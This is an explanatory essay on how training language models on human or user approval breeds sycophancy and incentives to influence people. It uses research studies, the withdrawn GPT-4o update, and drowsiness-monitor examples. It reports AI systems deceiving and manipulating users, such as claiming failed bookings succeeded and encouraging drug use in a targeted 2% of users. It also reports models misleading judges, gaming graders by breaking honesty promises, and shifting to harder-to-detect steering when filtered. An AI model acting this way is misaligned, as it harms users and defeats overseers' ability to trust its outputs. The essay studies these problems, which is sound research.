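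Under the theorem, optimisation can amplify a tilt towards agreement only if the reward already has one, and the same procedure reduces agreement when the reward favours corrections. Shapira and colleagues trace the tilt to the raters' comparisons. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits the raters' choices, agreeing answers get a higher average reward than corrections exactly when the average log-odds of their beating a correction are positive. Log-odds heavily weight lopsided results, so agreeing answers could win most comparisons and still score lower on average if a few of them lost almost every time. Raters might favour agreement because it seems more supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. The researchers conjecture that the bias is worse when the rater also wrote the prompt.

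Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models score agreement with the user above accuracy. They took factual questions from existing tests and added a mistaken hint from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate, and scored them with public reward models trained on human comparisons. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the answers meant to support the user scored higher on average. The share was similar across three reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

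The reward models scored the mistaken answer higher on 30% to 40% of prompts, which is a lot, though they favoured the truth on the rest. This is only a rough estimate, because the instruction to support the user may have produced warmer, more confident prose, and the reward models might have been responding to that style. Commercial developers often use much larger reward models, which may be better or worse at telling a correct answer from an agreeable one.

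The researchers then tested whether the tilt predicts behaviour. They divided the prompts by whether the reward favoured agreement or correction, and applied best-of-*N* selection to answers from a different model. As *N* grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less often where it favoured correction. This result is close to mathematically guaranteed, since the same reward model measured the tilt and selected the answers, but it shows that a tilt measured on one model's answers carries over to another's. A version of the second model that other developers had trained by reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic overall than the model it started from.

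If the reward favours agreement, developers can try to correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues show that the smallest change that stops agreement from rising is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. In the worked example, subtracting 1 closes the gap and leaves agreement at 30%. The researchers did not train a model this way. Doing so would require software that reliably recognises agreement, including agreement by omission, and training for a high score may produce agreement that the software misses. The correction also only returns agreement to the level of the starting model, which can be sycophantic even without RLHF.

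### Agreeing, misleading and changing people

Training on approval can make a model more likely to endorse what the user believes. It can also have worse results. The model may lead the person who rates it to accept a wrong answer as right, or its conversations may change what people believe, want or do. Agreeing with the user and misleading the rater can occur separately. A rater may know that a user's belief is false and still approve of a chatbot that agrees with it, because the tone is friendly. A model can also mislead a rater without agreeing with anyone, for example by writing a program with a hidden bug.

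Evidence for one of these outcomes is therefore weak evidence for the others. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) similarly separates how often a model uses manipulative tactics from whether people's beliefs and actions change, since the tactics can fail. Its experiments covered public policy, finance and health in the US, the UK and India.

### Wrong answers that people accept

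*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on models misleading the people who judge them. The models had about seven billion parameters, which makes them very weak by current standards, and were given two kinds of task with known correct answers. In QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long passages, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In APPS, a set of programming problems, it wrote a program.

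For QuALITY, the researchers trained with two reward models. One was based on people's judgements of answers and arguments for this kind of question, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the replies of two chatbots. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they imitated their raters, who usually wrote two or three simple tests for each program. They gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two easiest tests for the problem.

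The researchers then hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, to judge the QuALITY answers, and ten students with programming experience to judge the programs. The judges had three minutes per question with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes per program, and earned more when they were right. They did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

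| Task and training reward | Change in answers judged correct | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | Judges' errors, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| QuALITY, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| APPS, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

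People approved of the answers more often after RLHF, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY with the task-specific reward model and by 18.3 on APPS. After training, the QuALITY model's invented quotations and statistics were more convincing, and its arguments no longer contradicted themselves halfway through. On APPS, the faulty programs became harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote. The judges spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model, so they were not getting lazy.

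Wen and colleagues also came close to testing whether the tendency to mislead people comes from machine learning itself or from training on human approval. They trained the same kind of model on whether its answers were correct instead of on whether people approved of them. Its accuracy improved, and when it was wrong it misled people far less often.

The 18.3-point APPS figure comes from training that used no human approval. Passing two easy tests is a mechanical check, and it resembles approval only in being easier to satisfy than the real goal. The figure is therefore evidence about training on weak checks in general.

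Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later raised a bigger problem with the QuALITY results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They examined the code and found that the reward model was never given the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but not for being true. The model in training was given only the beginning of each passage, a few hundred words out of several thousand. They estimate that 86% to 88% of the examples did not contain enough of the story to settle the question. When they ran the original code, the model ended up giving the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time, and defending it.

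Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model. They gave the whole story to both models, switched to a newer model that could read that much text, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original experiment had found no improvement. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

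Wen's team replied in the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argued that widely used training software commonly cuts long texts, and that real raters do not have time to check a long article either. The second point has some force, because a rater with three minutes to check 5,000 words is not so different from a reward model that sees none of the story. But a model that has not seen the story cannot learn to be right and can only earn more reward by being persuasive, and a sensible developer would not train a chatbot that way on purpose.

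The researchers did not repeat the human study, the programming task or the training with the task-specific reward model, so nobody knows how far the 24.1 points would fall in a corrected experiment, though the new figure would probably be much smaller. The two papers suggest that training on approval produces misleading answers when the judge cannot check them and the model has no good way to find the right one. When the model can find the right answer, giving it may be the easiest way to win approval.

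### Feedback from users

Micah Carroll, one of the three investigators, had already helped show that training on approval can go badly wrong when users give the approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open chatbot that had been through safety training. They trained it on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users played by language models. The researchers collected conversations, trained on the ones with especially good or bad ratings, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving.

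The researchers built four kinds of situation, and the same kind of training signal produced different faults in each. When simulated users asked political questions, the chatbot learned to agree with extreme views. When users asked it to book a ticket and the booking tool failed, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip, because users rated honest reports of the error poorly. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made them much more likely to go ahead. The researchers had assumed that users who went ahead would enjoy it and rate the rest of the conversation more highly, though they concede that this is unrealistic.

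The fourth situation resembled therapy. Users described a temptation, such as drugs or violence, and gave the chatbot good ratings when it encouraged them. Most real users would not reward this, so the researchers also ran versions in which only some did. Even when only 2% did, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It distinguished the two groups using background information in the conversation. In the main experiment, that information described the 2% as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without such descriptions.

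The closed form suggests why so few users are enough. It applies to each prompt separately, so if the conversation reveals which kind of user is present, the best policy for the 2% does not depend on what the other 98% would like. Without that information, a model would have to treat everyone alike, as a driver monitor does when it cannot recognise its driver, and encouraging drug use would then lose far more approval than it gained. Using a rater hired to compare answers is usually safer in this respect, because the model has no information about the person who will judge it.

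The usual safeguards did not work well. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between the original model and the one that had learned to target 2% of users. Mixing in ordinary safety examples, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy conversations but improved the model's scores on those tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and instead steered people away from making one, which is harder to detect.

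Several larger models, up to Gemma-2 with 27 billion parameters, developed similar faults. The main limitation is that all the users were simulated. Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made them reward bad behaviour, so the experiment shows what training does when such users exist but does not measure how common they are.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real users' feedback on conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and looked for conversations that might disempower users in ways they would come to regret. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for this were a small share of the total, but users gave them a thumbs up at a higher rate than conversations in general. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies also sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher. The paper leaves open whether this reflects a flaw in short-term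 ratings or some people's lasting wish to hand over decisions.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes how a chatbot for a large consumer service was developed, also reports problems with user ratings. The developers trained models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs up or continue the conversation, but found them unsuitable as a direct reward for reinforcement learning. Users tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common, so the predictor learned to reward flattery. They rarely gave one to a clarifying question, only to the answer that followed, so the predictor favoured long answers over questions. It also gave too much weight to how happy the user was before the latest reply. The developers kept the predictions as one of several scores for choosing between sampled answers. This best-of-*N* selection probably has a weaker effect than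 training on the predictions, but it amplifies bias in the same direction.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The most prominent case outside the laboratory is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

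The update had added, among other changes, a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT users. OpenAI rewards its models for several things at once, including correctness, helpfulness and safety, and it believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward scores agreement with a false belief 0.5 below a correction. At β = 1, training on that reward alone would lower a model's rate of agreement from 30% to 21%. Adding a user-feedback reward that scores agreement 1 higher than a correction changes the combined gap to +0.5, which would instead raise agreement from 30% to 41%, even though the main reward still favours the correction.

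Approval also influenced the decision to release the update. The small number of users who tried the new version before launch seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the launch checks included no test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead because the user results were good. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first statement, which had already blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

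The case shows that the problem can reach hundreds of millions of people through an ordinary product update. It is less useful for working out how much user feedback contributed to the change, because OpenAI altered several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations and how recent its data was. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and did not publish a comparison with an otherwise identical version trained without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

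### How people respond to agreement

User feedback favours sycophancy if people like it, and whether this matters depends partly on how sycophancy affects them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often current chatbots take the user's side, then studied both questions with 2,405 participants.

The researchers gave 11 widely used models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In every post chosen, the community had judged the poster to be at fault. On average, the models endorsed what the poster had done in 51% of cases. They also endorsed 47% of a set of statements about harmful acts, such as forging a former supervisor's signature. These figures show how common sycophancy is but give little evidence about its cause, because the study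 did not compare models before and after training on approval.

In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers set up one version of the chatbot to take the person's side and another to disagree. On seven-point scales, people whose chatbot took their side were about one point more convinced that they had been right and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in somebody else's quarrel and read a single reply. The effects did not clearly depend on whether the reply sounded warm or mechanical, or on whether participants believed that a person or an AI had written it.

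This is evidence that people changed, though over a short time. The researchers measured intentions straight after the conversation and did not follow up on whether anyone made peace. The comparison also has no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as support. The difference could therefore arise partly because disagreeing chatbots made people more willing to apologise, and not only because agreeing ones made them less willing. All the participants were in the US.

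Participants judged the sycophantic replies to be 9% to 15% better in quality, trusted the chatbot more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Many described it as objective or fair. The Reddit community had sided against the poster when reading similar quarrels as outsiders, so people's preference for agreement may depend a good deal on whether the quarrel is their own. A developer who trained a model on ratings like those from the live conversations would reward the replies that left people less willing to apologise.

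## When training gives a system a reason to influence the person

Training on the ratings that Cheng and colleagues collected would not necessarily reward a reply for making people less willing to apologise. That change could be a side effect of a pleasing answer, and drowsiness alarms also affect people by waking them. A system has an incentive to influence only when it could score better by changing the person or thing that determines its score. Researchers look for such incentives by drawing a diagram of what affects what.

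### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram shows a decision problem as nodes joined by arrows. A decision node stands for a choice the system makes, and a utility node stands for the score it is trying to raise. Chance nodes stand for everything else that matters, such as the weather or a driver's mood. An arrow from one node to another means a change in the first can change the second. Arrows into a decision node show what information the system has when it chooses.

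Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, give the example of a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, and attendance affects the test results, so the lecturer has an incentive to influence attendance. Illness also affects attendance, but putting a lecture online doesn't affect who is ill. If it also led fewer students to visit the campus café, that would be a side effect, because café visits don't affect the test results.

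The graphical test generalises this. An incentive to influence something, *X*, can exist only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision to *X* and on to the utility. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define the incentive by a thought experiment. Let *U* be the utility and *X*(*d*) the value that *X* would take if the decision were *d*. Now give *X* that value, but leave the actual decision and everything it affects by other routes unchanged. There is an incentive to influence *X* if this would change the expected utility:

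E[*U* with *X* set to *X*(*d*)] ≠ E[*U*]

The inequality has to hold for every optimal policy. Suppose the best policy is to lecture in person. If the students' results would be different with the attendance an online lecture would have had, the lecturer has an incentive to influence attendance.

Everitt and colleagues proved that there is no incentive without a chain of arrows, whatever the numbers. If there is a chain, some set of numbers produces an incentive, but the actual numbers may not. The diagram also doesn't show how strong the incentive would be.

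### Labels, prophecies and reward models

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) diagrams the main ways of training an AI system. In its diagram of supervised learning, the system receives a question and chooses an answer. The reward depends on the answer and on the state of the world, which supplies the correct label. No arrow runs from the answer to the state, because the label doesn't depend on the system's answer.

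For a drowsiness detector, the question is a stretch of video, the answer is a probability, and the state is how sleepy the driver was when the video was recorded. During training, the only causal path from the answer leads directly to the reward, without passing through the driver. In a real car, the answer can affect the driver by setting off an alarm, but the trained detector still behaves as if it could not.

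Adding an arrow from the answer to the state of the world turns this into a diagram of self-fulfilling prophecy. Suppose a system predicts that a company's shares will be worthless in a week. If investors trust the prediction, they may abandon the company and bankrupt it, and the system is then rewarded for accuracy. Because the answer can affect the reward by changing the world, the system has an incentive to make predictions that bring themselves about. The incentive comes from an output-dependent signal, meaning a training signal that arises after the output and that the output can affect. Human approval is one such signal, but this example doesn't involve it.

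*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes a remedy that Stuart Armstrong proposed. For each question, somebody tosses a biased coin. On heads, people read the answer, but the system gets a reward of zero whether or not it was right. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and the system gets its score once the truth is known. In both cases, the system can't increase its reward by influencing the people who read its answers. Muting the alarm while test drivers rate their sleepiness, as the EU procedure recommends, works the same way as tails.

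In the diagram for reward modelling, the system's action changes the state of the world. People give feedback on what has happened so far, and that feedback trains the reward model that scores later states. The system is supposed to earn reward by changing the state, but its actions can also affect later rewards through the feedback, so it may have an incentive to influence that feedback.

Everitt and colleagues also include a node for people's preferences, with an arrow to the feedback but none coming in, so their diagram, read literally, gives the system no way to change what people want. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, eight turns with a chatbot changed how sure people felt about their own quarrels. A realistic diagram for a chatbot therefore needs an arrow from the action to the person, which puts the person on the chain as well.

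### The argument and its premises

The diagrams make it possible to state the approval explanation as an argument:

1. A system's output cannot change a fixed external label.
2. Therefore, training on fixed external labels never favours an output for its effect on the person.
3. A system's output can change whether a person approves.
4. Therefore, training on approval can favour an output for its effect on the person.

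A fixed label is, by definition, one that a system's output cannot change, but a given set of labels may not meet that definition.

Training on fixed labels can still favour an effect on the person if the examples are not fixed as well. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, consider a recommender that predicts what its users will click on. It could become more accurate by driving away the users who are hardest to predict, without changing what the remaining users click on. A drowsiness detector could benefit in the same way if the drivers it misjudged switched it off and so dropped out of the data.

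Fixed labels can also teach a system to influence people if somebody chose them for that purpose. A chatbot trained to imitate the replies users liked best has fixed labels, since nothing it writes can change them. But if users liked those replies because they were flattering, the chatbot will learn to flatter. The second step of the argument should therefore be only that training on fixed examples and labels does not reward a system for the effects of its own outputs.

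Approval is a reaction to an output, so the output can clearly affect whether a person approves. A reply can win approval by suiting the person as they are or by changing them, and the two are difficult to separate. A chatbot that agrees with a user's political view may only be matching it. But if the user becomes more certain and then rates the next reply more highly, the chatbot has gained approval by changing them.

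Training on approval *can* favour such effects, but whether it does depends partly on when people give the rating. A rating given right after a reply can reward only what the reply has done by then, while a rating given at the end of a long conversation can also reward an early reply that made the user easier to please later.

### A monitor that learns to stay silent

An example with invented numbers shows the argument at work. A driver is drowsy 5% of the time and regularly rates the monitor, whether or not it has just given a warning. The driver approves of silence 95% of the time in either state, since drowsy people seldom notice that a warning is missing, and approves of a correct warning 40% of the time. A monitor that never warns earns 95% approval. A perfectly accurate one earns

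0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 40% = 92.25%

If people prefer silence to false warnings as well as to correct ones, never warning gets the most approval, so approval training selects it. Training on expert labels would penalise that silence. If drivers are drowsy 5% of the time, a monitor that always gives drowsiness a probability of 5% has an average cross-entropy loss of 0.20, while one that always gives the right answer a probability of 99% has a loss of 0.01.

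Here, a warning irritates the driver, and the irritation lowers the rating. Training therefore favours silence because of its effect on the driver, who is spared the irritation. Few people would call that manipulation, but a driver who isn't warned could be killed.

The result depends on what drivers know when they give the rating. Suppose they watch a video of themselves after each trip and, for the times they were drowsy, approve of silence only 30% of the time. The silent monitor's approval rate is then 91.75%, slightly lower than the accurate one's. Approval is a better signal when the people giving it can see what the system got wrong.

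Now go back to the original ratings, and suppose that the 40% figure hides two kinds of driver. Four in ten always approve of a correct warning and six in ten never do, but both kinds are drowsy equally often. A monitor that cannot tell them apart still does best by staying silent. A monitor that recognises its driver has a better option:

| Policy | Approval from drivers who welcome warnings | Approval from drivers who object | Overall approval | Drowsy periods with a warning |
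|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never warn | 95.25% − 0.25 = 95.00% | 95.00% | 95.00% | 0% |
| Warn every drowsy driver | 95.25% | 90.25% | 92.25% | 100% |
| Warn only drivers who welcome it | 95.25% | 95.00% | 95.10% | 40% |

If a monitor is trained on driver approval, it earns the most reward by silencing warnings only for the drivers who object to them. Testing could easily miss this, because the monitor would work properly for any test driver who liked warnings. In Williams and colleagues' experiment with simulated users, the chatbot singled out a small group in much the same way. If the monitor were trained on expert labels instead, recognising the driver would not cause this harm, because a driver's dislike of warnings would not affect the loss.

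### When a warning changes the next label

A drowsiness detector can also affect drivers, and then learn from the effect, without any incentive to influence them. When a warning rouses a drowsy driver, the next label is "alert". If an engineer retrains the detector on data from cars with working alarms, it will learn that the signs it correctly recognised were not signs of drowsiness.

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is supposed to predict. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Other predictions defeat themselves. In a survey of the field, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) mention traffic forecasts. When a service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to it and fill it up. Drowsiness warnings also defeat themselves,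 but they are designed to make the prediction fail.

Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses a simple case in which the average outcome is *s* + *βf*. Here *f* is the prediction of the model in use, *s* is the part of the outcome that the model does not affect, and *β* measures the model's influence. If training minimises the squared error, each new version predicts

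*f*(new) = *s* + *β* *f*(old)

For a drowsiness example, again with invented numbers, suppose a pattern of slow blinks leads to a "drowsy" label 80% of the time without a warning. The car warns more insistently when the estimate is higher, and *β* is −0.5. The first detector learns from old recordings and outputs 0.8. Once it is in use, its warnings reduce the share of "drowsy" labels to 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the second version outputs 0.4. That version warns more gently and wakes fewer people, so the third outputs 0.6. The next two output 0.5 and 0.55, and the series settles at 0.8/1.5, or about 0.53.

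The 0.53 estimate correctly predicts how likely drivers are to be drowsy after the warning, but it is too low as a measure of how much they need one. The error can also differ between people. Suppose drivers with another blink pattern are labeled "drowsy" 60% of the time, and warnings do not wake them at all. Retraining leaves their estimate at 0.6, so the detector rates them as drowsier than the first group, even though they are less drowsy before any warning.

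Hardt shows that retraining settles in this model whenever *β* is between −1 and 1, and that a penalty on large predictions can make it settle under stronger influence too. Real systems may not settle. If a car warns whenever it predicts more than a 50% chance of a "drowsy" label, and those labels fall from 80% without a warning to 30% with one, successive versions will alternate forever between warning and staying silent. Perdomo and colleagues also found that retraining can fail to settle when a small change in the model has a large effect on the data.

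All this could make a detector dangerous, but no version gained anything by changing a driver. Each round of training compared possible detectors on data that already existed, and their effect on the next batch of data earned them nothing. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate two ways of reducing the loss. Let *φ* be the model in use, *θ* a possible replacement, and *D*(*θ*) the data that arise once *θ* is in use. Then

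Risk(*θ*, *D*(*θ*)) = Risk(*θ*, *D*(*φ*)) + [Risk(*θ*, *D*(*θ*)) − Risk(*θ*, *D*(*φ*))]

where risk means average loss. The first term measures how well the replacement fits the present data, and they call reducing it learning. The bracket is the part of the loss that comes from changing the data, and they call reducing it steering. Ordinary retraining minimises only the first term. An incentive to influence appears when a developer minimises the whole sum.

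An example from Perdomo and colleagues, with numbers filled in, shows the difference. A coin lands heads 70% of the time if the forecast is 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast above that raises the chance of heads by 0.2 points. Retraining settles on a forecast of 75%, and the coin then lands heads exactly 75% of the time. A forecast of 83% is less accurate about the chance of heads, which is then only 77%, but it has a slightly lower squared error (0.183 instead of 0.188) because it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

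Developers can unintentionally turn a system that learns from people into one that influences them. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if influencing the data would improve the score but the training method behaves as if it would not. In one of their tests, a model had to predict two random numbers whose average was zero, so the best guess was always zero. However, guessing above 0.5 for one of them made the other less variable at the next step, which reduced later errors. Models trained in the ordinary way did not learn to do this. The researchers then trained many models at once and regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. With large groups of models, this often produced models that made the worse guess to reduce later errors. In a simulated news service, the same method improved accuracy faster and changed users' interests more.

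A carmaker would do something similar if it tried several detectors in different cars and kept the one that scored best on labels from the cars it ran in. Even if each detector had learned from fixed recordings, this selection would favour one that made its drivers easier to predict. The labels therefore have to stay fixed both when developers train models and when they choose between them.

### Incentives without an agent

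An eye-closure classifier wants nothing, though talk of incentives seems to assume an agent that wants a high score. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks*, Everitt and colleagues accept that the utility is "a kind of fiction" after training, because the finished system receives no reward. They defend the diagrams because a trained system often acts as if it were still pursuing the reward, so the fiction predicts its behaviour.

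*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A thermostat is not an agent by this definition, because it would carry on as before if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Similarly, a trained network with frozen parameters is usually not an agent, but the network together with its training process is. The silent monitor's behavior can therefore depend on drivers' approval without the monitor wanting that approval, because the same training would produce a monitor that warned drivers if they came to like warnings.

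The diagrams also assume perfect optimisation, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in *Understanding Agent Incentives*. A small classifier may fall far short of that, so general ability and training on human approval could together produce a risk that neither would produce alone.

Even a capable system may not adopt an incentive in its training objective as a goal. A network could learn the habit of staying silent without representing ratings. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether reinforcement learning makes a model's behaviour depend on what it believes its grader rewards, where the grader is the automated process that scores its outputs. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, with the grader's described preferences reversed between the copies, and compared how the copies behaved.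 This method avoids stating the preference in the prompt, which a capable model might recognise as a test.

The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model could keep a promise of honesty to a supervisor or break it to finish the job. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finished tasks, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. On 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training, though more on some than on others.

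This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can turn an incentive into something like a goal. It is weaker evidence for the approval explanation, because the experiment concerned beliefs about an automated grader rather than a user's approval. The danger also does not always depend on a goal, since the silent monitor would leave drivers asleep at the wheel whether or not it represented their ratings. A goal would matter more in new situations, where a system that pursued ratings might find other ways to get them.

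### Where the diagrams can mislead

The graphical test can also miss an incentive. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues discuss a recommender that earns reward for clicks. The posts it shows change users' opinions, which affect what they click on, so the recommender has an incentive to influence those opinions. They suggest instead rewarding it for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original opinions. The user's changed opinions then no longer lie on any chain to the reward.

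Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on where the separate model came from. If a developer trained it on past clicks by people whose opinions the posts had already changed, its predictions include the effect of that change. If people had reacted to the posts differently, the model would predict different clicks, and the recommender would learn to show different posts. The recommender therefore adapts to how it influences people, even though the diagram shows no incentive to do so. Everitt and colleagues had seen part of the problem and warned that the predictions must leave out the effect of earlier posts. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the test is reliable only when the rules governing the other parts of the diagram do not depend on one another in this way.

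The same problem can arise in RLHF, even if developers keep the reward model fixed while they train the chatbot, so that nothing it writes during that stage can influence a rater. The reward model was trained on the choices of raters who had already read a set of answers. If confident false arguments persuaded those raters, their choices reflect that persuasion, and the reward model learns to score such arguments highly. Training the chatbot on this reward model can then favour text that misleads readers.

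## Cases that fall between fixed labels and approval

The human choices used to train a reward model are fixed labels, but they also record what people liked, so they fit neither side of the contrast between fixed labels and approval. That contrast combines three properties that a training signal can have separately.

### Three properties of a training signal

The training signal may come from the person being modelled, as when a driver rates her own sleepiness, or from an observer who rates it from video. A system scored by the person whose state it estimates can use that estimate to fit its behaviour to them.

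The signal may or may not depend on the system's output. If it does not, training cannot reward the system for influencing anybody.

Some training signals are favourable or unfavourable judgements of an output, such as a thumbs up, while others describe a state, such as a sleepiness rating.

A chatbot trained on its own users' ratings has all three properties, and a detector trained on an observer's ratings of recorded drives has none. Other systems have some of them:

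| Case | Does the person modelled supply the signal? | Does it depend on the system's output? | Does it express a judgement of the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector trained on drivers' own sleepiness ratings, warnings muted | Yes | No | No |
| Chatbot trained on paid annotators' choices | No | Yes, if they judge its own answers | Yes |
| Chatbot trained on a stored set of past preferences | Sometimes | No | Yes, of older answers |
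| Detector retrained on which warnings drivers dismissed | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Warning threshold adjusted after complaints | Yes, through the maker | Yes | Yes |
| System rewarded by an emotion or drowsiness classifier | Yes, often without meaning to | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Driver who learns to satisfy a monitor | No, a sensor does | Yes, on the driver's actions | No |

### Drivers who label themselves

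When a detector is trained on drivers' ratings on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS), the driver being modelled supplies every label. Training still does not reward the detector for pleasing anyone, because when the warnings are muted, the driver has no detector output to react to.

One good reason to ask people how they feel is that outsiders often judge it differently. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared the emotions writers reported for their own posts with those outsiders assigned to the same text, using a list of 27 emotions plus "neutral". Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), ranged from 0 to 0.45. Averaged over the emotions, human annotators from the writer's own group spotted 29% of the cases writers had reported, and other annotators spotted 24%. Language models did better on most emotions but still matched the writers poorly. A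 classifier trained on outsiders' labels therefore learns how people come across, which can differ considerably from how they say they feel.

A small change in procedure would turn self-ratings into approval. If the dashboard displayed the detector's estimate and asked the driver to confirm or correct it, the driver would be judging an output, and someone who resents being called sleepy could change a sleepiness rating from 8 to 6. A carmaker might see this as a cheap way to collect more labels, and the resulting file of ratings would look the same as one collected with the display switched off.

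### Raters who are not the user

Paid annotators who judge answers to other people's questions express approval, but they are not the people the chatbot is modelling. An annotator gains nothing from hearing that a stranger is right, so one might expect the use of annotators to prevent flattery.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* analysed human preference data released by Anthropic and found that matching the user's beliefs and biases was highly predictive of which answer people chose. Truthfulness and an assertive tone were also predictive. In a separate test, people who had not written the question sometimes preferred a convincing defence of a misconception to a correct answer. They had more trouble telling the two apart as the misconceptions became more challenging.

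Shapira and colleagues call labelling "author-coupled" when the rater also wrote the prompt, and they conjecture that this makes the problem worse. Someone who writes a mistake into a prompt usually believes it, whereas a stranger may not, so the author has an extra reason to reject a correction.

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of raters could matter. Suppose raters who share the user's mistake prefer the agreeing answer 80% of the time, and raters who don't share it prefer it 40% of the time. If people rate answers to prompts they wrote, the agreeing answer wins 80% of comparisons. If strangers rate the answers and 30% of them share the mistake, it wins 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 40% = 52%. If a model that initially agrees with the false belief 30% of the time is trained as before at β = 1, its agreement rises to 63% with the prompt writers' ratings but only to 32% with the strangers'.

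No study appears to have tested the conjecture directly. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) provide the nearest evidence in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used a language model to grade how far the answers in three human-preference datasets validated what the user had said. The grader matched the majority view of three human labellers on 92% of 299 examples. The datasets record choices made by crowdworkers (Anthropic's HH-RLHF), visitors to a website (Chatbot Arena) and annotators in five countries (Community Alignment). The gap is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

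| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap | Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

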